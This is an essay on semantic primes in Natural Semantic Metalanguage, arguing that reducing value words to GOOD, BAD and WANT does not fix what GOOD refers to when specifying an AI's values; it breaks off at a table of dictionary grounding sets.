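# Why reducing value words to GOOD, BAD and WANT does not settle what GOOD refers to

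## Semantic primes, meaning and reference

Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM) is a theory of word meaning that the linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard have developed together since the mid-1980s. They hold that all languages share the same small set of word meanings that are too simple to define, and that speakers can use this set to paraphrase the rest of their language. These meanings are called semantic primes. Linguists write them in capitals (GOOD, WANT, BECAUSE) because a prime is a single meaning and most English words have several. Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, gives the example of MOVE, which is the meaning of "move" in "I can't move" but not in "Her words moved me".

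The argument for expecting semantic primes is old. A word can be defined only with other words, and those words only with others. Unless the definitions run in a circle, they must stop at words that nobody defines. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole made this argument in 1662, and Goddard (1998), in *Bad Arguments Against Semantic Primitives*, uses their passage against a modern critic who thinks the regress has no end. Leibniz hoped for a full catalogue of the undefined words, which he called the alphabet of human thoughts.

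Philosophers had mostly dropped the idea by the nineteenth century. The Polish linguist Andrzej Bogusławski revived it in 1963 in a paper that a journal did not accept, and Wierzbicka heard him speak on it in Warsaw a year later. *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* (Wierzbicka 2021) describes what followed. She proposed 14 primes in her 1972 book and moved to Australia the next year. Colleagues there began testing the list on languages such as Yankunytjatjara, Chinese and Ewe, and it grew until 2014, when she and Goddard announced that it was complete at 65. They have since reworked one prime (HAVE became MINE) and added none.

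WANT was on the list of semantic primes from the start, but Goddard dates the addition of GOOD and BAD to the late 1980s and early 1990s. The thirteen concepts that Wierzbicka (1977) put forward in *Mental language and semantic primitives* include "want" and "don't want" but no word of praise or blame. So for some fifteen years, anyone who took the list to be complete had to suppose that "good" could be defined in simpler terms. The people with the best reason to keep the list short then gave up trying to define it, which counts in favour of GOOD as a prime. The verdict is still provisional because, as Goddard says, nobody can prove that a meaning has no definition, only that every attempt to define it so far has failed.

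### What makes GOOD and BAD primes

Goddard counts a meaning as a prime if nobody can paraphrase it in simpler terms. It should also have an equivalent in every language, and the primes together should be enough to paraphrase everything else. Most attempts to define GOOD fail because "approve", "value" and "positive" are all more complicated than GOOD itself. The only serious candidate is WANT, since "this is good" might just mean "I want this" or "people want this".

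Goddard has two objections to defining GOOD in terms of WANT. First, a speaker who calls something good presents the verdict as objective, not as the desire of any particular person or even of people in general. Second, the definition gives strange results in ordinary sentences. "She said something good about him" does not mean that she said something about him that I want, or that people want. Both objections concern what speakers *mean* by "good". They leave open whether good things are good because of what people want.

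BAD is a separate prime and cannot be defined as NOT GOOD. Goddard points out that although whatever is bad is not good, many things that are not good, such as most pebbles, are not bad either. Anyone who writes down values in this vocabulary therefore relies on two undefined evaluative words.

Not everyone accepts that the list of semantic primes is universal. Wierzbicka discusses Kenneth Hale, who agreed that all people share a set of basic concepts but doubted that every language has words for them, and Nicholas Evans, who thinks that different languages have overlapping but not identical sets of basic concepts. She considers the case against HAVE PARTS the most serious empirical challenge. The evidence for GOOD is stronger, since Goddard found a word for it in every language he checked.

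### How linguists write and test an explication

An explication is a paraphrase that uses only primes, or primes and a few "semantic molecules", which are simpler words that linguists have already paraphrased. Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. The linguist collects sentences that use the target word in the same sense, drafts a paraphrase, substitutes it for the word in those sentences, and checks whether the meaning stays the same. The paraphrase should carry the word's main implications, contain nothing superfluous, and translate easily.

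Goddard's 1998 explication of "X lied to Y", which he takes from earlier work by Wierzbicka, has four lines. The easiest way to see the purpose of each line is to imagine the explication without that line.

1. "X said something to person Y." Without this, a burglar who lays a false trail of footprints has lied to the police.
2. "X knew it was not true." Without this, nearly all honest conversation counts as lying.
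3. "X said it because X wanted Y to think it was true." This line keeps out actors and people who are being sarcastic.
4. "People think it is bad if someone does this."

To test the explication, we can put its four lines in place of "lied" in the sentence "Tom lied to his boss about the train". The result is clumsy, but a native speaker can judge whether it means the same. In 1998 TRUE was still only "under consideration" as a prime, although the explication uses it twice. It was on the list by 2002.

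BAD occurs in the fourth line, but only inside a report of what people think. If Tom lies to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, he has still lied, and the fourth line still holds, because it describes what people generally think of doing this sort of thing, not whether what Tom did was good or bad. Someone could learn the full meaning of "lie" from this explication and still be undecided about whether any lie is bad. Other explications use the evaluative primes more heavily. Goddard's six lines for "envious" include GOOD, BAD and WANT. The envious person feels something bad when they think that something good happened to someone else and not to them, that this is bad, and that they want such things too.

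The grammar is as restricted as the vocabulary. Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) lists the permitted frames for GOOD, such as "something good happens", "do something good (for someone)" and "it is good if ...". The chart's rules for writers exclude "and", "or" and all comparatives, including "better than", because not every language has them.

Drafting is slow. An experienced analyst can spend weeks or months on one explication, which is why Baartmans and colleagues trained language models to do it. They also automated the checks. For adherence to the rules they use a score,

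legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words,

so that a text made up entirely of primes gets 10. For accuracy they hide the target word *w* in an ambiguous passage *x*, have a model guess it, and measure how much the explication *e* helps:

Δ = log p(*w* | *x*, *e*) − log p(*w* | *x*).

A good explication makes the right word much more probable, so Δ is large. The paper also checks for superfluous lines and missing implications. Its two small models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, wrote better explications by these measures than OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o.

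This kind of test compares words with other words, whether the judge is a native speaker or a model using log-probabilities. It can show that a paraphrase of "cruel" is faithful. But two people who accept that paraphrase may still disagree about whether boiling a lobster is cruel, and the test gives no evidence about which of them is right.

### Intension, extension and what fixes reference

Philosophers distinguish a word's intension, the concept it expresses, from its extension, the set of things it applies to. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" express different concepts but apply to nearly the same animals. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and what it stands for in the world.

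NSM is a theory of intensions. Goddard wrote in 1998 that its notion of meaning is "purely intensional" and that primes are not supposed to correspond to anything in an objective reality. In 2002 he described GOOD as one of several elements that are inherently subjective and vague, and added that a shared word for GOOD does not mean shared views about which things are good. Neither he nor Wierzbicka promised an extension for GOOD, so it would be unfair to fault NSM for not providing one. The lack of an extension is a difficulty for people who want to use the primes for a purpose that requires one.

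Settling what GOOD refers to requires a theory of what makes a word refer to one thing and not another. In the most familiar kind, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever fits the description. This works fairly well for "lie". Its four-line paraphrase is a description, and given the extensions of SAY, KNOW, TRUE and the other primes in it, one could in principle use it to tell which utterances are lies. The theory does not work for GOOD, at least if the description has to be a paraphrase, because a prime is by definition a meaning that has no paraphrase. Something other than a paraphrase must therefore fix the reference of GOOD.

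The best-known example of reference depending on more than a speaker's beliefs comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Its inhabitants speak English and call the liquid "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so a speaker on Earth and their double on Twin Earth could have had all the same beliefs about "water", such as that it falls as rain and quenches thirst. Putnam concluded that their words still referred to different liquids. People on Earth used "water" for the same kind of liquid as the one around them, which was H₂O even though nobody knew it yet.

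If that is right, what words refer to depends on the world as well as on what speakers have in mind. It also depends on other people. Putnam said that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet he thought that his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell. The argument about water rests on a judgment about an imaginary case, and it will not persuade a reader who thinks that "water" covered both liquids in 1750. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) sorts the views on whether language models understand language partly by whether their holders trace reference to internal or to external causes.

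Speakers in 1750 could not have defined "water" in a way that separated H₂O from XYZ, yet the word had a definite extension. So the lack of a definition for GOOD does not prove that it lacks a definite extension. But speakers agreed about which samples were water, and those samples turned out to have a common structure. It is not obvious that either is true of GOOD.

### Why the primes look attractive for specifying values

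Value specification is the task of stating what an AI should aim at precisely enough for the AI to act on it. The statement must cover situations its writers never thought of, and if it is to speak for more than one culture, its words should not belong to only one. Many everyday value words do not meet this second requirement. Wierzbicka's usual example is "fair", which she regards as a concept particular to English. She proposes writing in primes instead, and has drafted tenets for a charter of global ethics this way, such as "It is bad if people want to do bad things to other people". People can discuss such a sentence in any language that has the primes. Some AI researchers have independently hoped that a short list of concepts would be enough. *Conceptual Analysis for AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI might need to understand only a few human concepts properly,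 rather than every morally significant one, although its examples, such as limited side effects, are narrower than GOOD. There is also some evidence that language models already contain the primes. *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the primes are recoverable inside four fairly small models. It also reports that in one of them, an intervention based on primes controlled emotion about three times as strongly as the best alternative from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people evaluate events. That result concerns emotion and does not show that the models apply GOOD to the right things.

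The ban on comparatives is inconvenient here because an AI that has to choose between two imperfect options needs to know which is better, and the metalanguage has only terms like GOOD and VERY GOOD. There may be a way around this.

A harder problem is that paraphrasing every value word with GOOD, BAD and WANT would not settle what GOOD and BAD refer to. Wierzbicka's tenet contains BAD twice, and to act on it, an AI must know which of the things people do to one another are bad. Surgery presumably isn't and torture is, but the tenet does not distinguish them. A commenter on *How to store human values on a computer*, a different kind of proposal published online, complained that it amounted to telling the computer to do good things and not bad things, and that if this were enough, the alignment problem would be trivial. The same complaint applies to a specification in primes unless something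 outside the paraphrases determines which things count as GOOD and BAD, and continues to do so through an ontology shift, when a better model of the world replaces the kinds of things an AI reasons about.

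## The case for leaving GOOD undefined

One complaint about a specification written in the primes is that it amounts to "do good things". A defender of the primes can reply that every specification leaves some words undefined, so an undefined word is not a fault in itself, and that GOOD is a better word to leave undefined than "fair" or "welfare" if people everywhere already understand it.

NSM linguists do not make this case about AI. Wierzbicka wants people from different traditions to use the primes when they discuss global ethics. Baartmans and colleagues, who do work on AI, suggest that primes could make a language model's reasoning easier to read and its output easier to translate, which is different from using primes to give it values. Someone could combine these arguments into a proposal to state an AI's values in primes.

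### Where definitions stop

Not everyone accepts that definitions have to stop at undefined words. In 1981, the linguist Roy Harris rejected verbal definition altogether because he thought it led to an endless regress. He could not imagine a definition that would make further definition unnecessary.

Goddard replies that seventeenth-century philosophers had already explained how this could happen. Arnauld thought that words such as "to be" and "to think" need no definition, because everyone understands them so well that explaining them only obscures them. Wierzbicka's *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later* quotes Leibniz as saying, similarly, that no definition can make the primitive concepts clearer and that we understand them "by themselves". On this view, the choice of where to stop defining is not arbitrary, because a definition is finished when all its intended listeners already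 understand every word in it.

Dictionaries leave no word undefined, so their definitions are eventually circular. This does little harm to a reader who already knows one of the words in a circle, but that reader is then relying on the word without a definition, and the dictionary doesn't mark which word it is.

Goddard starts from the premise that a technical formalism is not clear until somebody explains it in ordinary language. That seems right about a function that assigns a number to every outcome, which someone might give an AI to avoid relying on ordinary language. The mathematics determines what the AI does with the numbers, but whoever chooses them has to know what they measure, and the natural answer is how good each outcome is. The premise is a weaker objection to a function that a machine learns from examples, since nobody has to explain that function, though somebody still has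 to choose the examples.

Harris also doubted that a basic set of concepts could produce the vocabularies of the world's languages. He granted that all people might share such a set, but he thought the plausible candidates were too few. The best reply is an example of what a few primes can express together. In Goddard's explication of "happy", a happy person feels the way people feel when they think, roughly, that very good things have happened to them, that they had wanted such things, and that they want nothing else at the moment. Most of this meaning comes from GOOD and WANT. A linguist can distinguish "happy" from similar words such as "pleased", "content" and "jubilant" by changing the thought.

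The regress argument shows that definition has to stop at some words, but not that GOOD is one of them. The reason for including GOOD is that attempts to define it have failed. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore used a different argument to conclude that "good" cannot be defined. Whether everyone understands GOOD is a separate question, which linguists have tried to answer by looking for the word in many languages.

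### How universal are GOOD and BAD?

Deborah Hill noticed that philosophers write about good, bad, true and right as though speakers of every language shared these concepts. For her 1987 master's thesis, *A cross-linguistic study of value-judgement terms*, she gathered information from native speakers of 15 languages, including Arabic, Ewe, Finnish, Kannada, Tagalog and the Australian language Arrernte. She concluded that GOOD and BAD do not depend on any particular language. She also examined "true" and "right" in five of these languages and concluded that both concepts are language-dependent.

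Hill also found that in many languages, including English, "bad" has a narrower range of meaning than "good". For example, English speakers say "a good while" but not "a bad while". So BAD is not simply the opposite of GOOD, which is another reason for NSM to keep both.

NSM Approach's *Browsing results for GOOD*, part of an online bibliography, classes Hill's thesis as research that experienced NSM practitioners supervised or advised on, so it was not an outside test. Hill was at least willing to reject candidates, but Goddard and Wierzbicka later made one of those she rejected, TRUE, a prime. In *English*, a book about the cultural assumptions in the English language, Wierzbicka (2006) maintains that people can say the exact equivalent of "this is true" in any language. Perhaps five languages were too few, or Hill analysed them wrongly. Results of this kind may also depend a good deal on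 who does the analysis.

GOOD has kept its place on the list of primes. Goddard (2001), in *Lexico-Semantic Universals*, reviewed about 100 meanings that scholars had proposed as universal. Many that seem basic to an English speaker failed, including "water", "go" and "eat". Japanese, for instance, has separate words for hot water and water that is not hot. Of 48 candidates that were not already primes, Goddard thought only 12, such as "mother" and "hand", had much chance of being universal. The primes did better, with at least 40 of the 60 or so counted as relatively secure, including GOOD, BAD and WANT but not TRUE. He also warned that no one can be certain a meaning is universal, because linguists have good enough information on too few languages.

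Von Fintel and Matthewson, two linguists outside the school, look at this survey in *Universals in semantics* (2008). They reject the idea that all meanings are combinations of primes, and they disagree with parts of Goddard's discussion. They nevertheless call the NSM studies perhaps the most careful ones on universal words, and they accept that some small list may survive close scrutiny. The short list they take from Goddard includes "good", "bad" and "want". This is a concession from unsympathetic readers, but they did not check those three words themselves. They checked another author's list against St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, and found that several supposed universals were missing. For example, the language has no single word for "cold", but different words for a person who feels cold, for cold weather and for an object that is cold to the touch.

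More independent evidence comes from psychology. In *Human Attribute Concepts* (2014), Saucier, Thalmayer and Bel-Bahar chose 12 languages from different families and continents, including Maasai, Hopi, Inuktitut and Fijian, so that borrowing was unlikely to explain anything they had in common. Two of the researchers read a whole dictionary of each language and extracted every term that could describe a person, nearly 17,000 in all. Only 28 concepts, including "good" and "bad", appeared in all 12 languages.

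The method is coarse, however. Saucier and colleagues counted a concept as present if the dictionary's author had used the English word, or one with the same root, as a translation. By that standard St'át'imcets has "cold", because the usual English translation of each of its words for cold contains "cold". A language with three separate words for three kinds of goodness would likewise count as having "good". The dictionaries show that people in very different societies praise and criticise one another in terms that translators naturally render as "good" and "bad". Only closer analysis can show whether those terms have exactly the same meaning, and NSM linguists have done most of that analysis.

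BAD has met more direct opposition. John Myhill argued in 1996 that it should be removed from the list of primes because it can be broken down into simpler meanings, Biblical Hebrew has no word for it, and linguists can do without it in their analyses. Durst (1999), in *BAD as a semantic primitive*, reconsidered these findings and reached a different conclusion. The dispute matters for writing values in primes because prohibitions need BAD. Wierzbicka's draft tenets of global ethics begin "It is bad if ...", and if Myhill were right, the claim that they can be expressed in everyone's language would be much weaker.

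### Two senses of "good"

Saucier and colleagues also point out that the English word "good" has two major senses when it describes a person, "morally good" and "competent". A good burglar, for example, is competent but not morally good. If a prime is a single meaning, it is fair to ask which of these two meanings GOOD is.

Grammar may help separate the senses of "good", as Goddard argues it does for the verb *kulini* in the Australian language Pitjantjatjara. *Kulini* can mean "think", "listen" or "heed", and one writer took this to show that Pitjantjatjara speakers cannot distinguish the three. Goddard replies that the verb has three meanings rather than one vague one, because each sense has its own grammatical frame that excludes the others. English "good" behaves somewhat similarly. A competent person is usually good *at* something, but the frame "it is good if someone does this" leaves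 no room for "at burglary". An author who uses only such frames can keep most of the competence sense out.

Wierzbicka says that good and bad apply across many domains and "are by no means restricted to moral discourse". For example, "It is good if someone does this" could be advice about health. This breadth is an advantage for a universal vocabulary, since the line between moral and other kinds of goodness may itself vary between cultures. It is less convenient for a specification, because its writers would have to say in primes which kind of goodness they mean.

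### The dispute over WANT

The evidence for WANT is more contested. In a 2008 paper, Olesya Khanina surveyed 73 languages and found that their usual expressions for wanting typically also have other meanings. She argued that some languages always express wanting together with something else, and concluded that WANT is not a universal prime.

Goddard and Wierzbicka (2010), in *'Want' is a lexical and conceptual universal*, value Khanina's data but reject her conclusion. They object that she ruled out polysemy (one word having several distinct meanings) in advance. British speakers say that a dirty car "wants washing", and nobody infers that they can't tell wanting from needing. NSM has always allowed two primes to share a word, and Griffith University notes on its chart that FEEL and HEAR do so in some languages.

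Goddard and Wierzbicka also say that Khanina misunderstood what counts as expressing a prime. In NSM, a prime can be expressed by an affix or a fixed phrase, not only by a separate word. According to *'Want' Complement Subjects*, a chapter of the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, quite a few languages have no independent verb for wanting and express it with a marker, such as an affix on the verb.

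The appeal to polysemy is reasonable, but it could be abused. If linguists may split any awkward word into two meanings when the theory needs it, no language could ever count against a prime. The grammatical test that Goddard applied to *kulini* guards against this, provided that linguists apply it to the words for "want" in the languages Khanina surveyed. It also helps that NSM linguists have dropped proposed primes when some languages had no equivalent, as Goddard reports they did with "imagine" and "world". If they dropped WANT too, the damage to GOOD would be limited, because on the NSM view GOOD does not contain WANT.

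### "Right" and "wrong" as English concepts

To have an advantage over other moral words, GOOD must be more widely shared than they are. Wierzbicka's most detailed example of less widely shared words is the pair "right" and "wrong". She says that many languages have no equivalents of these words, or of "duty" and "ought", and that the philosopher Jonathan Harrison was mistaken when he wrote in 1971 that other languages have equivalents of "right" and "wrong". All of these languages, she says, have equivalents of "good" and "bad", such as *baik* and *buruk* in Malay.

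Much of Wierzbicka's evidence comes from translation. A character in Ovid sees the better course and follows the worse, but in Samuel Garth's English version these become "the right" and "the wrong". An English reference work defines conscience as "the sense of right and wrong", although Thomas Aquinas, whom it discusses, wrote of *bonum* and *malum*, good and bad. In a children's poem by Mayakovsky, a small boy asks his father what is good and what is bad. Wierzbicka says a Russian father could not talk to his son about right and wrong in the same way, because Russian does not have the words.

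She thinks the English pair took its modern form fairly recently. In Shakespeare "wrong" is mainly something that one person does to another. "Right" was connected with straight lines, and people could speak of the "rightest" way, as if conduct could be more or less close to an ideal. During the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries the two words increasingly appeared as a pair, like the right and left hand, and a moral choice came to look like a choice between two options that a person could settle by reasoning. Her explication of "this is right" has four parts:

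1. If someone thinks that it is like this, this person thinks well.
2. If someone thinks that it is not like this, this person doesn't think well.
3. It is like this.
4. People can know that it is like this.

If Wierzbicka's analysis is correct, an instruction to do what is right implies that there is one good way to act in each situation and that people can find it by thinking well. That may be true, and many philosophers believe something like it, but it is a substantial claim about ethics. Anyone who wants a specification to include it should argue for it openly instead of bringing it in through the word "right". The wording "It is good if someone does this" does not imply that claim.

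Saucier and colleagues found "right" in all of their 12 languages except Inuktitut, and "wrong" in all except Kuna, whose dictionary they suspected of leaving out many words for human attributes. They were unsure whether the words could describe people in every language, and Wierzbicka could fairly reply that a lexicographer who writes "right" next to a foreign word has not shown that the two have the same meaning. But if these dictionary translations are too loose to be evidence that "right" is universal, they are also too loose to be strong evidence that "good" is. The main evidence for the contrast between the two words would then be Wierzbicka's own comparisons, which are strongest for European languages.

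People can understand a concept that their language has no word for. Saucier and colleagues give the example of English speakers understanding *Schadenfreude*, and Wierzbicka can hardly disagree, since she explains "right" in primes that she expects Russians to understand. Her point is that people who negotiate in terms of right and wrong require everyone else to learn a piece of English moral history first. Using GOOD and BAD lets them all start on more equal terms, even if they go on to disagree about which acts are good.

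### How well explications survive translation

If the primes are universal, a text written in them should lose little in translation. Baartmans and colleagues tested this with 149 hand-picked words. Several language models wrote explications of the words, including two, called DeepNSM, that the team had trained for the task. The researchers then used Google Translate to put each explication, as well as ordinary dictionary definitions, into a language it is known to translate poorly and back into English.

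Each text that came back was compared with the original in two ways. BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases. Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of meaning, so a paraphrase can still score well. Higher scores mean that the text changed less. The larger DeepNSM model scored higher than the dictionary on both measures in all five languages.

| Language | BLEU, dictionary | BLEU, DeepNSM | Similarity, dictionary | Similarity, DeepNSM |
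|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur | 22.9 | 37.0 | 69.6 | 84.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 35.1 | 55.6 | 79.6 | 91.7 |
| Dzongkha | 19.6 | 23.3 | 73.3 | 82.0 |
| Dinka | 24.4 | 32.4 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| Abkhaz | 26.9 | 33.2 | 78.0 | 85.4 |

It is less clear how much of the gain is due to the primes. The weakest model, a small Llama model without the special training, wrote bad explications. Only 29 per cent of its words were primes, and nearly half of its texts used the word they were supposed to explain. Yet averaged over the five languages, it achieved about three quarters of DeepNSM's gain over the dictionary in embedding similarity, and about a third of the gain in BLEU. Its texts did contain more primes than the dictionary definitions, which had 8 per cent, but part of the advantage probably comes from other features of the format, perhaps its short and repetitive sentences. The BLEU scores are better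 evidence for the primes.

The experiment also provides little evidence about GOOD. Baartmans and colleagues removed the primes from their list of training words, as the theory requires, because a prime has no explication. The models therefore used GOOD to explain other words but never had to explain GOOD itself.

Translating an explication into another language and back also could not reveal what GOOD refers to. If Dinka speakers applied their word for "good" to quite different acts from those English speakers call good, Google Translate would still translate "good" into the Dinka word and back again, and the explication would get the same score.

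## Why definitions built on GOOD do not settle what is good

Translation tests cannot detect a difference in what people apply GOOD to, and explications do not settle what BAD covers, even after linguists have reduced "unfair", "cruel", "dishonest" and a few hundred similar words to GOOD, BAD and WANT. A definition built on BAD shows how the extension of "unfair" depends on the extension of BAD, and it would be equally correct whatever BAD covered. The reduction therefore replaces the question "what is unfair?" with "what is bad?" without answering either. Explications can help to answer the second question only when combined with something other than a definition, such as people's verdicts on particular acts.

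### The explication of "That's not fair"

One of Wierzbicka's examples of unfairness comes from a book by the Australian writer David Malouf. A boy has found a magazine, and a man called Kenny wrenches it away from him. The boy yells that it's not fair, because he found it. Her explication of "That's not fair" has nine components, which amount to the following in this case.

1. The boy says that people can know that Kenny did something bad.
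2. Other people who know about it will say the same, because they all think about some things in the same way.
3. They think like this:
4. when people want to do things with other people, they know that there are kinds of things they can do;
5. they know that there are other kinds of things they can't do;
6. the reason is that doing those things would be bad for the other people;
7. and they know that people can count on nobody doing them.
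8. People can know that Kenny did something of this kind.
9. Because of this, other people can tell Kenny that he can't do things like this.

BAD occurs twice, in the verdict on Kenny and in the reason for the rules. WANT occurs once, in the line about people who want to do things together. The list does not mention finding or owning. The boy believes that finders may keep what they find, and the words "like this" could describe that rule or almost any other.

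Wierzbicka kept the explication this general on purpose. She points out that fairness is not simply a matter of treating people equally, as many English speakers believe, since a father can be "strict but fair" with an only child. A lawyer in a lawsuit also wants things that are bad for the other side, and this is unfair only if the lawyer breaks generally recognised rules. She says that the meaning of "fair" does not specify what those rules are, and that specifying which kinds of things count as unfair would be "an impossible task". Wierzbicka, one of the founders of NSM, adds that the meaning of "good" does not specify which things are good either, which is the main premise of the objection.

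The explication can still correct mistakes about what "unfair" means. On her account, a seller in a Moroccan market who quotes each customer a different price is not being unfair, because the buyers and the seller do not think they share a constant set of rules about prices. An AI that had learned to treat "unfair" as "unequal" would misjudge the seller.

### Two villages that share a definition

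Imagine two villages on a coast where storms wash up valuable timber. In the northern village, timber belongs to whoever first drags it above the tide line. In the southern village, it belongs to everyone, and people share it out. A man drags a beam home and keeps it. The southerners say this is not fair. The northerners say it is fair, and that taking the beam from him would be unfair.

Both villages use the word exactly as Wierzbicka describes. In each, people want to do things together, know there are things they can't do, and explain that those things would be bad for others. In the south the neighbours would lose their share, and in the north the man would lose what he worked for. A linguist could test the explication in either village and find that it fits, and an interpreter could translate each village's complaints for the other without losing any meaning.

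The southerners assert that the man did something bad and the northerners deny it. This would be only a difference in local rules if "not fair" meant "against our rules", but the explication opens with the claim that people can know that the man did something bad, and neither KNOW nor BAD refers to a village. The two villages therefore cannot both be right unless BAD has a different extension in each, and in that case the shared explication does not show this difference. Either way, an AI instructed to avoid unfair acts still does not know whether to help the man carry his beam.

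### Why more definitions do not help

The trouble comes from a property of definitions that logicians call conservativeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), a definition that introduces a new word should be *conservative*, meaning that it should not let anyone establish new claims in the old vocabulary. For example, nobody should be able to learn something about the moon just by defining a word. A stricter version forbids a definition from ruling out any previously available interpretation of the old words, where an interpretation gives each word an extension.

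It is easy to see why ordinary definitions meet the stricter requirement. They have the form

unfair(*x*) =df φ(*x*),

where φ is an expression that contains only old words, among them BAD. Once the old words have extensions, φ picks out a definite set of things, and that set becomes the extension of "unfair". Every interpretation of the old vocabulary therefore grows into exactly one interpretation of the larger vocabulary, and none drops out.

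A small case shows what this means for BAD. Take four acts:

- a shopkeeper triples the price of bottled water after a flood;
- an aid worker serves her own cousins first;
- a diner eats an octopus;
- a man who lives alone drinks himself to sleep every night.

Each of the four acts is either bad or not, so BAD has 2⁴ = 16 possible extensions. Define "unfair", in a much simplified form, as "bad, and against a rule known to people who do things together". Suppose everyone agrees that the shopkeeper and the aid worker broke such a rule and that the diner and the drinker did not. Then "unfair" covers what the shopkeeper and the aid worker did if BAD covers all four acts, and covers nothing if BAD covers only eating the octopus. Each of the 16 possibilities gives "unfair" an extension, possibly an empty one, so the definition rules out none of them. Adding definitions of "cruel", "selfish" and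 a thousand other words would not rule out any either. BAD is *unanchored*, meaning that the definitions built on it leave its extension undetermined and, as a prime, it has no definition of its own.

Suppose instead that everyone agrees on one verdict, that tripling the price was bad. This rules out the 8 extensions that do not include the shopkeeper's act and leaves 8. A second agreed verdict, on the octopus, would leave 4.

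General claims can also rule out extensions. Wierzbicka's draft tenet "It is bad if people want to do bad things to other people" consists of primes, but it is not a definition. If we replace the octopus in the example with the shopkeeper's wish, the day before, to triple the price, the tenet excludes the 4 extensions in which tripling the price is bad but wanting to do so is not, and 12 remain. A specification in primes could therefore narrow what GOOD refers to if its writers included substantive claims like this one. They would then have to defend those claims as ethics, and could not do so by pointing out that every language can express them.

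A verdict is closer to an *ostensive* definition, in which someone points at a thing and says what to call it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that ostensive definitions can fail to be conservative, and its *Notes to Definitions* add that experience can restrict both the interpretation of words and the range of things under discussion. The restriction comes from the thing pointed at, which no paraphrase contains.

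### How verdicts on "unfair" acts narrow BAD

This comparison slightly underrates explications, because conservativeness is a requirement on definitions of new words, and people were calling acts "unfair" long before Wierzbicka explicated the word. If her explication matches their usage, their judgments about what is unfair are also judgments about what is bad.

Suppose everyone agrees that one of the four acts, the aid worker serving her cousins first, was unfair. By the simplified definition, that act was bad, so only 8 extensions of BAD remain. A verdict that someone was not unfair can rule out just as many. If everyone agrees that the shopkeeper broke a known rule but was not unfair, then he did nothing bad, and again 8 remain. The verdict that the solitary drinker is not being unfair rules out none, because he breaks no rule of the relevant kind and so would not be unfair even if it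 were bad to drink like that.

The reduction can help researchers combine opinions expressed with different value words. Without it, English speakers' opinions about what is unfair, cruel or dishonest would be evidence about three separate concepts, and opinions in other languages would be even harder to combine. Wierzbicka notes that the Polish word *sprawiedliwy* is close to "just" but not the same, since Poles can apply it to a parent or a teacher, whom English speakers no longer call "just". If explications of all these words contain BAD, researchers can pool the opinions as evidence about that one word.

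Pooling people's verdicts helps only as far as the verdicts agree. If one person says that the shopkeeper did something bad and another says that he did not, none of the 16 extensions fits both verdicts. How often people disagree in this way is an empirical question, and the answer affects whether their judgments could fix what GOOD refers to.

Real cases also involve many more than four acts. With *n* acts and agreed verdicts on *k* of them, 2^(*n*−*k*) extensions remain, and an AI will keep meeting acts that nobody has judged. To apply the old verdicts to a new act, it needs to know which similarities between acts matter morally. For example, tripling the price of water after a flood could be considered more like theft or more like an auction, and the explication of "unfair" fits either answer.

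### Explications that only report what people think

Some evaluative words express more than a judgement that something is GOOD or BAD. Goddard, Taboada and Trnavac (2016), in *Semantic Descriptions of 24 Evaluational Adjectives, for Application in Sentiment Analysis*, define words that are common in film and book reviews. On their account, someone who calls a film "awesome" thinks, roughly, that it is very good and that people can think it can't be like this. Thinking this makes the speaker feel something very good. Someone who calls a mistake "terrible" thinks that it is very, very bad and that something very bad can happen because of it. With "awful", the bad thing can happen to someone, and with "dreadful", to people. They use this difference to explain why "an awful pimple" sounds ordinary and "a dreadful pimple" sounds odd.

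The explications of "inspiring" and "depressing" end by saying that people can think "this is good" or "this is bad" about the thing, so the thought does not belong to the speaker in particular.

In all these explications, the evaluation is part of a report of what somebody thinks or could think. The same is true of the last line of the explication of "lie", which says that people think it is bad to do this. This structure suits sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of opinions in text, which aims to find out, for example, what reviewers think of a film. It is much less useful for narrowing down what BAD refers to. If a neighbour calls the shopkeeper's behaviour awful and we accept the remark as true, we accept only that the neighbour thinks the behaviour was very bad. The neighbour may be mistaken, so this is compatible with all 16 extensions of BAD.

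"Unfair" is different because Wierzbicka wrote that people can *know* that the person did something bad, and people can only know what is true. Anyone who accepts "That's not fair" as true therefore has to accept that the act was bad. If she had written THINK instead of KNOW, they would only have to accept that people can think it was bad. NSM linguists choose between KNOW and THINK to match how people use the word being defined, and it would be strange if that choice also decided how much we can learn about what is bad.

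Reports of what people think would be exactly the right evidence of what is bad if things were bad because people think them bad, or at least if what people think fixed the reference of BAD. But that is a theory of reference, and it does not follow from the explications.

### What dictionaries leave undefined

Whole dictionaries have the same limitation. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) treated four English dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it helps define. They looked for the smallest set of words a person must already know to learn all the others from definitions alone.

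The search begins by removing every word that defines nothing else. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) gives "apple", "banana" and "tomato" as examples. Removing them leaves other words with nothing to define, so the procedure repeats until no such words remain. The words that are left, about a tenth of the dictionary, are its *kernel*. Many of them can still be defined by others in the kernel. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) calls the smallest set of words that can define all the others a *minimal grounding set*.

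| Dictionary | Words (first meanings only) | Kernel | Minimal grounding set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

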